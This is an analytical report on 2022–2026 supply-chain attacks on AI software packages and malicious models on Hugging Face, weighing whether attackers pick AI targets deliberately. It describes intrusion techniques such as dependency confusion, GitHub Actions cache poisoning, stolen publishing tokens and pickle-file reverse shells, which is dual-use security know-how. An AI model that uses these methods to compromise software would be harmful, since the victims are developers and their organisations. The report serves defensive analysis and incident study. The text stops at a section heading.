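- Did attackers choose AI packages because of AI, or because the packages were popular and easy to compromise? A fair test has to compare AI packages with other packages of similar reach.
- How many of the malicious models on hubs are real attacks, and how many are tests or false alarms?
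- What do attackers earn from an AI developer that they couldn't earn from any other developer? If the answer is very little, AI's rising value hardly enters their calculation.
- Can someone who gets in through a public library or a hub reach a frontier model, either to steal it or to alter it?
- Are attacks becoming cheaper? Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI to speed up attackers' planning and operations. In that case attacks could multiply with no increase in what each one earns.
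- Do defences keep up once the attacks that moved to other platforms are included?

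## PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024: what the early attackers did and wanted

In December 2022, an attacker got malware onto PyTorch users' machines without breaking into PyTorch. Besides its stable version, the project publishes a nightly version, rebuilt every day, for people who want the latest changes. The nightly version needed a library called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker registered it and uploaded a package that worked like the real library but also contained the malware.

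pip, the standard Python installer, now found two packages called torchtriton. PyTorch (2022) explains that PyPI takes precedence in that case, so pip chose the attacker's package. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

Anyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package. Users of the stable version were safe. SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reports more than 2,300 downloads of the package. The malware may have stolen data from fewer machines, because it ran only when a program loaded the triton library, which PyTorch doesn't do by default.

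The malware collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables, the keys developers use to log in to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes. Passwords and keys fit easily within that limit, but the weights of even a small language model are thousands of times larger.

PyTorch withdrew the affected nightly packages, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the trick.

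### Was the uploader a researcher?

On 1 January 2023, the person who claimed to have uploaded the package apologised and said it was security research. This person claimed to have reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December, before PyTorch's public warning, and to have alerted other affected companies through their bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws. They said the program collected more data than in their earlier research because a machine's name and username had often not been enough to identify the company. They also claimed to have deleted all the data.

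Some of the evidence fits this account. The domain that received the data carried a notice explaining the supposed research, and a thief would have had little reason to warn Facebook during the theft. Yotam Perkal of the security firm Rezilion, quoted by SC Media, accepted that the uploader had reported the problem in advance. He called the case unethical but not malicious.

But the notice falsely said that the program sent only descriptive data such as the machine's name. Identifying victims might justify collecting a company e-mail address, but not private login keys. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* points out that other attackers have posed as misunderstood researchers. It also quotes Paul Ducklin of the security firm Sophos, who said the malware only scrambled the stolen data, so anyone who recorded the network traffic could read it. Wiz's *Malicious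 PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* advised victims to replace their keys because nobody had verified the uploader's claims.

The most important claim is that the uploader reported the problem to Facebook in advance, but neither SC Media nor Dark Reading includes confirmation from the company. If the claim is true, the uploader was probably a reckless researcher, but the victims' keys were copied from their machines either way.

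### How pull requests and build caches let outsiders in

The attack on Ultralytics two years later went through the project's build pipeline. It relied on two features that many projects use, and attackers have exploited both since.

Anyone on GitHub can copy a public project, change the copy and propose the change to the project in a pull request. Many projects have a pipeline that automatically tests or reformats each pull request before a maintainer reads it. When the pull request comes from a stranger, GitHub normally runs these jobs with a read-only token and without access to the project's secrets.

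Some jobs need more access, for example to label a stranger's pull request. For these, GitHub offers the "pull_request_target" setting, which gives the job the project's secrets and, in many projects, permission to change the code. This is safe if the job only reads the pull request. If the job runs the proposed code, or copies the stranger's text into a command, the stranger can take control of the job. GitHub's documentation has warned about running strangers' code this way since 2021 (Nesbitt, 2026, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*), but GitHub has added no technical safeguard that prevents it.

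A build cache saves time by storing files, such as downloaded libraries, that the pipeline needs repeatedly. A job handling a stranger's pull request may share the cache with the job that builds releases. In the talk *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, William Woodruff (2025), an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, said that GitHub did not securely separate the caches of a project's different branches and gave every job a token for writing to the cache. An attacker who controls a minor job can therefore store altered files and wait for the release job to load them, a technique called cache poisoning.

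### What two researchers could do to PyTorch

Two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, broke into PyTorch's pipeline in 2023 and published their findings in January 2024. Their attack was related to cache poisoning and came before the first known criminal use of a poisoned cache against an AI package.

PyTorch ran some pipeline jobs on its own machines instead of GitHub's disposable ones. By default, GitHub requires a maintainer to approve these jobs only if the person proposing the change has never contributed before. The researchers got past this check by correcting a typo in the documentation, and their next pull request ran without approval. Because the machine wasn't wiped after each job, the researchers could stay on it and collect secrets from other jobs.

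SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that the stolen tokens gave the researchers access to more than 93 PyTorch code repositories, including private ones, and administrative control of several. The researchers also obtained keys to PyTorch's Amazon cloud account. They could have published malicious releases of PyTorch and, according to a later summary of their work from the security firm Praetorian, added code directly to its main branch. An attacker with that access could have reached far more people than the torchtriton uploader did, including users of the stable version.

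The researchers reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, which had created PyTorch. Two months later, Meta said it considered the problem mitigated. The researchers disagreed, and after further discussion Meta paid them $5,000. The researchers had recommended requiring approval for every outsider's pull request and wiping the machines after each job. PyTorch adopted a set of other controls instead of the approval rule, and Stawinski wrote that he and Khan hadn't studied them closely enough to judge them.

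Khan had first used the method against GitHub itself, and the pair found thousands of other projects with the same problem, so the research doesn't suggest that AI projects were unusually vulnerable. They tried PyTorch early because it was popular.

### Four malicious versions of Ultralytics

Ultralytics' image-recognition package had almost 60 million downloads when the attack began, according to Schneier (2024), in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*.

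On 4 December 2024, an outsider opened two draft pull requests from branches whose names contained commands. An Ultralytics job that formatted contributions ran with the project's permissions and copied the branch name into a command, so it ran the attacker's commands too. Ultralytics had fixed this flaw in August, but a later change brought it back ten days after the public warning, according to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026).

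The job exposed four secrets: a temporary token for the job itself, a token for a bot account that helped maintain the project, a token for writing to the cache, and an old PyPI publishing token. The attacker used the cache token to plant altered files, and the release job loaded them while building version 8.3.41. Woodruff thinks the attacker also used the bot account to start the release, after removing a check on who could start one.

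Users reported the problem after one noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the source on GitHub and another saw the processor running at full load. People could download the malicious version for about 12 hours.

Ultralytics then released 8.3.42 as a fix, but it contained the same malware. ReversingLabs explains that the maintainers hadn't found the source of the malicious code, and the release job was still using the poisoned cache. This version was available for an hour. Version 8.3.43, published later that day, was clean. In *Cacheract*, Khan advises projects not to use any caches when building releases, because the time saved is not worth the risk.

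The attacker returned on 7 December. Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing, which needs no long-lived token, but had never cancelled its old token. The attacker used that token to upload two more versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* says investigators could tell the two rounds apart because the pipeline had left signed records only for the first.

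| Malicious version | Published | How the malware got in | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December | Poisoned build cache | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December | Same poisoned cache | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December | Leftover publishing token | Sent environment variables and a list of files to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Leftover publishing token | Mined cryptocurrency, on Linux only |

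*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the third malicious version sent data from infected machines to a free web service. Short accounts of the attack often leave this out and mention only the mining. The service kept only the first 100 messages at each address, and infected Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Of the 50 Linux machines in the data, 44 were running jobs on GitHub Actions, where environment variables often contain secrets. Schulz and colleagues, who work for the AI security firm HiddenLayer, believe the attacker was gathering information about possible targets before returning to mining. Scanners also flagged several Ultralytics models on Hugging Face, but the researchers concluded that these were false alarms and that the attack involved no malicious model.

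The same weaknesses remained common. In May 2026, when attackers used them against Mistral AI's package, Nesbitt found both in 1,348 code repositories linked to PyPI packages. Fewer may be open to attack, because his scan covered only the pipelines' configuration files, not protections set elsewhere.

### Why the attackers took so little

The Ultralytics attacker could run code on the machines of everyone who installed a very popular AI package, and mostly used them to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Woodruff said everyone had been lucky that the attacker chose something "relatively harmless and noisy". The torchtriton uploader obtained login keys that could have given access to other companies' systems, but there is no public evidence that anyone used them. If that uploader really was a researcher, that would explain the restraint, but the Ultralytics attacker's decision to mine cryptocurrency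 would still need an explanation.

The attacker may have lacked skill. Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, called the attack sophisticated, but Woodruff disagreed, saying that the attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* supports Woodruff. The firm recovered a file that the attacker had deleted, which was a copy of a demonstration Khan had published. The attacker also relied on a free web service that filled up in under a minute, which looks amateurish. Yet the attacker knew how to steal secrets, since version 8.3.45 did so, and then removed the feature from the next version. Lack of skill may explain why the attacker tried nothing more ambitious, such as tampering with models, but not why they stopped stealing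 secrets.

The attacker does not seem to have worried much about being noticed, despite deleting files and branches used in the break-in. A miner that runs the processor at full load is easy to spot, and the attacker installed another two days after users had exposed the first. A quiet credential stealer would probably have lasted longer.

The lack of a buyer is a more plausible explanation. A miner earns its owner money directly, whereas someone who steals passwords has to sort through them and then use them or find a buyer. The torchtriton uploader claimed that a malicious person would have sold the data to the highest bidder, but that doesn't show there were any bidders. An attacker working alone might prefer a small, immediate income. None of the investigators found any sign that the Ultralytics attacker had tried to sell anything, though a private sale might leave no public trace.

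The attacker may also have had no interest in AI. The miner would have worked just as well in a library for building websites. It made little use of AI developers' graphics processors, because Monero's design favours ordinary processors. The code in 8.3.45 copied all environment variables without looking for keys to AI services in particular. GitGuardian says attacks of this kind often target machine-learning projects and names PyTorch and TensorFlow, but the best-known break-ins to those two projects' pipelines were researchers' demonstrations. Khan had also used cache poisoning to compromise projects that had nothing to do with AI, including the web framework Angular.

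The last two explanations are hard to separate, because an attacker who wanted to steal a model but had no buyer might have installed the same miner. Both fit the record better than lack of skill or fear of being noticed. Neither attack needed a large payoff to be worthwhile, because registering torchtriton on PyPI was free and the Ultralytics attacker copied a published script. C in the payoff condition was so low that even a modest income from mining could have justified the attempt, whatever an AI model was worth.

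## The 2026 attacks on AI packages: were they chosen because they are AI?

The best-known attack on an AI library in 2026 began with Trivy, a free scanner that companies of all kinds use to check their software for security flaws. Attackers took over Trivy, which has nothing to do with AI, on 19 March. Five days later, they used a token stolen through it to publish malicious versions of the AI library LiteLLM. Attackers went on to compromise several other AI packages between April and November. How attackers got into each package is the first evidence of whether they were looking for AI.

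### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers had stolen an access token for Trivy about three weeks earlier. Akamai reports that they got it through a misconfigured job using "pull_request_target", a GitHub setting that can expose a project's secrets to a stranger's pull request.

Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines and pick a version by its label. The attackers redirected 76 of 77 labels to malicious code, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Pipelines using those labels then ran the attackers' code without any change to their settings. The code searched for credentials in the machine's memory and in the places developers usually store them. Akamai says this appears to have given the attackers the secrets of every organisation whose pipeline ran Trivy during the exposure window.

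The attackers, who called themselves TeamPCP, soon used what they had taken. From 20 March they spread a worm (malware that copies itself from victim to victim) through npm. It stole npm publishing tokens from each infected machine, looked up which packages those tokens could release, and published new versions containing itself. On 22 March the group renamed 44 code repositories belonging to Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, and added the boast "TeamPCP Owns Aqua Security". That day the worm's infrastructure also served a script that erased computers with Iranian time and language settings and installed a backdoor on others. On 23 March the group compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and on 24 March it reached LiteLLM.

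LiteLLM's maintainers lost control of the package through Trivy, which they had been running to check their own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of their pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing tokens. The pipeline also didn't fix which version of Trivy it used, so the compromised scanner ran there and could read the release token. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, so the project's source code on GitHub stayed clean.

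Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the uploads at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. The first version ran its malware only when a program used a particular part of LiteLLM. The second put the malware in a file that Python runs every time it starts, so it could run on computers where LiteLLM was installed but not being used. Both versions collected cloud credentials, login keys for other computers, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and left behind a program that checked for further instructions.

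The attackers made a mistake that exposed them. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again, which started another copy, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found that the new version of LiteLLM had frozen his computer. Integrity360 puts his discovery at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated messages and used stolen maintainer accounts to close the discussion.

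### How many victims the March attack had

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. But NHS Digital, in its alert to England's health service, put the period at almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. This figure is reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The maintainers' figure of 40 minutes can't be right, because PyPI received the first report an hour and 19 minutes after the upload and took another hour and 12 minutes to act. PyPI doesn't specify which of the two uploads it counted from, but they were only 13 minutes apart.

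The window allows a rough upper limit on the number of downloads. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million in one day. If people had downloaded it at that rate for three hours, and everyone had received a malicious version, the total would be:

3.4 million × 3/24 = 425,000 downloads

With PyPI's shorter window, the limit falls to about 359,000. PyPI counted a little over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an earlier figure of over 40,000, but that was for "a compromised version", so it may have covered only one of the two.

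The true number is far below the limit mainly because many users fix, or "pin", the version they install, so their computers kept downloading an older, clean LiteLLM throughout the attack. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe for the same reason. But some victims hadn't thought about pinning LiteLLM because they received it as a dependency of another AI tool.

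There were even fewer victims than downloads. A build pipeline may reinstall its libraries every time it runs, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads in an afternoon. Security firms and mirror sites also download new releases automatically. Some people who installed the first malicious version never used the part of LiteLLM that triggered the malware.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A second firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations. Both figures appear in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). They are much better evidence of the number of victims than a download count, because they are based on stolen data, but they aren't exact. A company may own several domains,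 and a domain could appear in the archive because a supplier's machine held a password for it. The archive may also be incomplete.

If all 119,000 downloads had gone to those 2,488 domains, the average would have been about 48 per domain, which is believable for companies with busy build pipelines.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (August 2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. This is more than three times the number of malicious downloads PyPI recorded, so most of those pipelines can't have fetched the package from PyPI themselves. The figure shouldn't be read as 434,000 victims of the LiteLLM attack. It may count records of pipeline runs in the stolen data, or include data stolen elsewhere in TeamPCP's campaign.

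### PyTorch Lightning and the worm in May

On 30 April, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that automates the repetitive parts of training a model with PyTorch. Its users train their own models, unlike LiteLLM's users, who mostly send requests to models trained by others. The compromise alone doesn't show that the attackers deliberately targeted Lightning, although an attacker seeking AI developers would find more of them among its users than among those of almost any general-purpose library.

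The next attack shows why. On 11 May, researchers at the security firm Aikido discovered a worm later called "Mini Shai-Hulud", after an earlier worm on npm. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident reports that the worm put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. The two PyPI packages belonged to AI companies: Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, and Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks models' output. The npm packages included TanStack's web libraries, through which the malware reached two devices at OpenAI.

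Mistral's package is a small library that lets a program send requests to Mistral's models. The malware ran when a program loaded the library. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, but it sends requests directly instead of using the library, so its users were not affected this time.

The attackers used the weaknesses in pull-request jobs and build caches that had let an outsider into Ultralytics in 2024. Their identity is less clear. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, TeamPCP was still stealing credentials in May, but that doesn't show that the group released the worm.

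Attackers also hijacked Microsoft's Durable Task, a Python library for running long chains of jobs reliably, in May. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* mentions the hijacking as a precedent for what happened to Microsoft in November.

### LiteLLM again in October

The second attack on LiteLLM began on 27 May, when someone at the company published by mistake a settings file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool it used for managing AI agents. The team noticed, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what followed, based on the maintainers' investigation.

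On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose changes to the company's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do, so the attacker gained full control of every repository. Within minutes, the attacker used that control to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

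The attacker then waited 11 days. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release pipeline to a copy of the project with a nearly identical name, started a release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

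On the day of the attack, LiteLLM first suspected that someone had exploited a recently repaired flaw and found the engineers' tokens in its logs. It published the corrected account two days later.

PyPI quarantined the malicious version after an hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images, which had been safe in March, were infected this time and stayed available for over two and a half hours. The security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Nobody has identified the attacker.

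### Microsoft's Agent Framework in November

On 17 November, an attacker published a malicious version of Agent Framework, Microsoft's free toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. StepSecurity, one of three firms that analysed the malware, pointed out that the second upload showed the attacker still had access after the first quarantine, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026).

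The malware looked for environment variables whose names suggested passwords or keys, read the variables of up to 300 other running programs, and copied credential files for Microsoft Azure, Docker, Hugging Face and other services. It also requested new access tokens from Azure. Changing the stored passwords might not lock out a thief who had obtained one of those tokens, though there is no confirmation that Azure issued any.

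Few people seem to have installed it. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates around 150 downloads, based on a usual rate of about 6,900 a day. At that rate, 150 downloads would cover only the first 31 minutes. The two windows total 39 minutes, which gives nearly 190 downloads, though users who had pinned an older version would lower that number. Microsoft closed the project's code repository as a precaution and at the end of November could not say when it would reopen. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* reports that investigators had not linked the attack to any known campaign.

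No other hijacking of an AI package seems to have become public by early December. On 2 December, the security firm Island described a new campaign on PyPI, but its eight packages were ordinary utilities, including one for reading e-mails. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* reports that none had more than a few hundred downloads. The attackers had created the packages themselves rather than taking over a popular project.

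| Date and target | Way in | Exposure window | What the malware sought | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March: Trivy | Token stolen through a badly configured pull-request job | — | Credentials in build pipelines | TeamPCP |
| 24 March: LiteLLM | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 2 hours 32 minutes | Cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets | TeamPCP |
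| 30 April: PyTorch Lightning | — | — | — | — |
| 11 May: TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI | Weak pull-request jobs and build caches | — | Credentials | — |
| 21 October: LiteLLM | Leaked key that the company had not cancelled | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes for Docker images | Cloud credentials, browser logins, login files of AI coding assistants, keys stored by LiteLLM | Unknown attacker |
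| 17 November: Agent Framework | Publishing access on PyPI | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | Azure and other cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, OpenAI and Hugging Face keys | No known campaign |

A dash marks a missing detail.

### What TeamPCP chose and what it stumbled on

In March, TeamPCP was able to publish LiteLLM because LiteLLM ran Trivy. Datadog's list of the software hit that month includes more than 60 npm packages, dozens of them for handling insurance policies, claims and bills. LiteLLM is the only AI library on the list. In May, the two AI packages on PyPI made up just over 1% of the packages hit, although some of the npm packages may also have belonged to AI companies.

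Another worm in August followed the same pattern. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* give different counts of infected packages. The libraries that TechRadar names, such as Keyv and Cacheable, store data temporarily for programs of every kind.

These numbers are weaker evidence that attackers don't care about AI than they seem, because worms infect whatever packages the stolen tokens can publish. If one token belongs to a company with 40 insurance packages, the count goes up by 40 even though nobody decided to attack the insurance industry.

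The attackers did choose to target LiteLLM. They registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's to receive the stolen data, and wrote malware to fit inside the package. Whether they chose it because it is an AI package depends partly on which other packages they could have hijacked that day. If Akamai is right about how many organisations lost secrets through Trivy, the attackers probably had plenty of tokens to choose from. PyPI's account names two Python packages that they hijacked with tokens exposed through Trivy. They attacked LiteLLM first and telnyx, a library for phone services, three days later. One AI package out of two is too few to show a preference.

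A post by the attackers suggests that popularity appealed to them. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says researchers read the post as a clue to the next target, which the attackers described only as a GitHub repository with more than 35,000 stars, the bookmarks people give to projects they like. The attackers were boasting about the target's popularity, so the post may not reveal everything they wanted.

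Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, has a different explanation. He calls the pattern "deliberate" and says that TeamPCP went after tools that run where companies keep valuable secrets. Trivy and Checkmarx's scanner need access to a company's code, and often its credentials, to work. LiteLLM has to hold the keys to the models it connects to. On this view, the attackers chose LiteLLM for its access to secrets, and AI mattered only because it was the reason LiteLLM had that access.

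Raj's explanation fits the March campaign best, although it doesn't fit telnyx well. It accounts for the two security companies, which a search for AI targets does not, and it gives a reason besides popularity why attackers with many stolen tokens would pick LiteLLM. AI's value could still matter under this explanation, because LiteLLM's growing store of keys would attract even thieves with no interest in AI.

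### Was the second attack on LiteLLM aimed at AI?

LiteLLM may have been attacked twice for reasons unrelated to AI. Attackers return to other victims too. They hijacked Microsoft's Durable Task package, which isn't an AI library, in May, and Microsoft's Agent Framework six months later. LiteLLM had also left a way in both times: a scanner with access to publishing tokens in March, and a leaked key in October. Anyone searching GitHub for leaked keys could have found that key without caring what the company made.

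LiteLLM's haste may have contributed more to the attack than its value as a target did. The project relaxed its release rule to publish updates faster, and the leaked key belonged to an experimental tool for AI agents. If AI companies are growing so quickly that they take more such shortcuts, attacks on them will succeed more often even if a stolen AI key is worth no more than any other. In the payoff condition, p rises and C falls while V stays the same.

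The attacker's actions after getting in are better evidence of an interest in AI. The October malware looked for the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to copy credentials and model settings from the database in which LiteLLM stores its users' keys to AI services. A standard credential stealer wouldn't target this database, so somebody had studied LiteLLM and written code specifically to take this data.

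The attacker also seems to have wanted to use the stolen keys for AI services. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker took no more than about four and a half hours to start checking which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach. AWS credentials have many other uses, such as renting computers or reading a company's files, so checking for AI models first suggests a particular interest in them. The Vanguard USA was summarising other reports, though, and doesn't say what else the attacker may have tested.

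Datadog's detailed description of the March malware mentions wallets, cloud accounts and databases but nothing specific to AI. Corgea (2026) lists AI-provider keys among the secrets that the March attack exposed, but the malware could have picked these up simply by copying all the environment variables, as the Ultralytics malware did in 2024. The October malware, by contrast, searched for AI credentials in places where only AI credentials are kept.

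The theft of AI keys is otherwise weak evidence that attackers targeted AI, because thieves now find these keys almost everywhere. In November 2026, criminals broke into more than 19,000 web servers through a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They chose the servers because of that flaw. The categories of stolen data in TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* add up to about 54,000 credentials, of which 2,989, or 5.5%, were for AI services.

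It is therefore unclear whether the November attackers chose Agent Framework because it is AI software. Their malware looked for OpenAI and Hugging Face keys, but these were only two items on a long list. The attackers put special effort into Azure, which suggests they were at least as interested in Microsoft's cloud customers as in AI developers.

The choice of Agent Framework does count against the idea that attackers simply pick the most popular package. It had 192,534 downloads a month, or roughly 44,000 a week. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM at about 23 million a week, around 500 times as many. An attacker who could choose any package on PyPI and only wanted the most victims wouldn't have picked Agent Framework. Perhaps this attacker wanted to reach people who build AI agents for large companies, or perhaps the attacker had stolen one publishing token and used it on the package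 it gave access to.

Of these cases, only the October attack has good evidence that the attacker made a particular effort to get things that AI developers have. That evidence concerns what the attacker did with LiteLLM after finding a way in, so it doesn't establish that the attacker set out to find an AI company.

### The comparison that is missing

We can't tell from single cases whether attackers prefer AI packages. We would have to compare AI's share of the packages that attackers hijacked with its share of the packages they could have hijacked instead.

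The cases above seem to give the first number. They include eight hijackings on PyPI: LiteLLM twice, telnyx, PyTorch Lightning, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI, Durable Task and Agent Framework. Six of the eight hit AI packages. If AI packages made up a fifth of the popular packages on PyPI, attackers choosing at random would have hit one or two AI packages.

But this is a list of well-known attacks on AI packages, plus two others that came up along the way, so it was bound to be mostly AI. AI's share might be much lower in a complete list of PyPI packages hijacked in 2026. The eight entries also aren't independent choices, because one worm infected both Mistral AI's and Guardrails AI's packages, and LiteLLM appears twice. The second number, AI's real share of popular PyPI packages, is missing here, and the one-fifth figure is only an illustrative assumption.

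npm can't fill the gap. AI packages were a tiny part of the victims there, but they are probably a small part of npm as a whole too.

A fair comparison should account for how easy each package was to hijack as well as how popular it was. Nesbitt's scan for weak pipelines already provides part of the data. Someone could sort the projects he flagged into AI and non-AI and check which ones attackers later hijacked. If the AI projects were hijacked no more often than non-AI projects with similar numbers of users, weak pipelines and popularity would be enough to explain the attacks.

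## Malicious models on Hugging Face: how many are real attacks

An attacker can put malware on a model hub by opening an account and uploading a file, without stealing a publishing token or breaking into a build pipeline. Malicious models should therefore be common, but estimates of their number differ about a hundredfold. JFrog detected 495, or about 167 per million models on Hugging Face. A scan of the whole hub on 26 November 2026 found five malicious repositories (folders that hold a model's files) among 3,273,389, or about 1.5 per million. Part of the gap may come from security researchers' tests, which scanners can wrongly flag as attacks. The scans also looked in different places, and attackers have hidden malicious code in several.

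### Code hidden in pickle files

Pickle files, which can run code when opened, attracted attention first. In 2024 JFrog checked models on Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged around 100, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Early in 2025 ReversingLabs described two more, which used an evasion technique the firm named "nullifAI". Opening either file created a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to a fixed internet address that let whoever controlled the address run commands on the machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed both models because it mishandled damaged pickle files, a fault the company has since fixed.

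ReversingLabs thought the two models looked "more like a proof-of-concept" than a working attack, and the details support this. Neither imitated a popular model. One had a row of zeros for a name and came from an account called "who-r-u0000". The uploader had compressed both files in a way that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so most people who tried one would only have seen an error. A criminal looking for victims would probably have made the files more appealing and easier to use.

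Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) adds that the models stayed online for more than eight months, judging by screenshots. One of them, "ballr7", had a name similar to those of models JFrog had found earlier, so the same people may have made both sets. JFrog saw signs that researchers were responsible but had doubts, because a researcher's test is usually harmless, while these files gave a stranger real access to the machine. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the uploaders criminals, since the person behind torchtriton also took far more than a test required. The models found in 2024 and early 2025 were probably experiments, some of them reckless.

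Later pickle cases are harder to classify. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10-kilobyte file that was presented as Alibaba's language model Qwen2 but contained no model. It was online for three days in March and had 108 downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model from May that read sensitive files and environment variables and contacted outside servers. The first uploader's account name and the second model's name both included the word "test", which suggests an experiment, but an attacker could choose such a name too.

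Rapid7 blames malicious actors for the pickle files it found on Hugging Face, which installed remote access trojans, malware that lets an attacker control a machine from a distance. It also says other researchers have found pickle files that deliver Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Both criminals and hired security testers use these tools, so those files may not all be real attacks.

### A false OpenAI release

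In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May a fake version from the account "Open-OSS" had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to download the folder and run a script. The script appeared to load a model while it downloaded and ran a credential stealer. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on other systems.

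The attackers didn't need a pickle file or a flaw in any library, because the users ran the program themselves. There is little doubt that this was a real attack and not a researcher's test of the hub's defences, because the stealer took browser passwords, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. It also tried to disable Windows' security monitoring. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded from another account on 24 April.

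Hugging Face's counter showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer calls the repository's figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and a last name followed by three digits. False likes don't prove that the downloads were false, but someone who creates hundreds of accounts to push a repository up the trending list has the same reason to automate downloads. The number of victims is unknown, but it must be far smaller than the download count, because a victim also had to run the script on Windows. Hive Security nevertheless writes of "244,000 download opportunities", which implies that each download put somebody at risk.

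The people behind the fake may have had no special interest in AI. The server that supplied the stealer also supplied a second malicious program, which contacted an address known from an earlier attack on npm. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers attribute the malware in that attack exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese group. HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns are "possibly linked". If they are, the same thieves were using whatever public repositories they could and used OpenAI's new model as a convenient disguise.

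### Fake models that mined cryptocurrency

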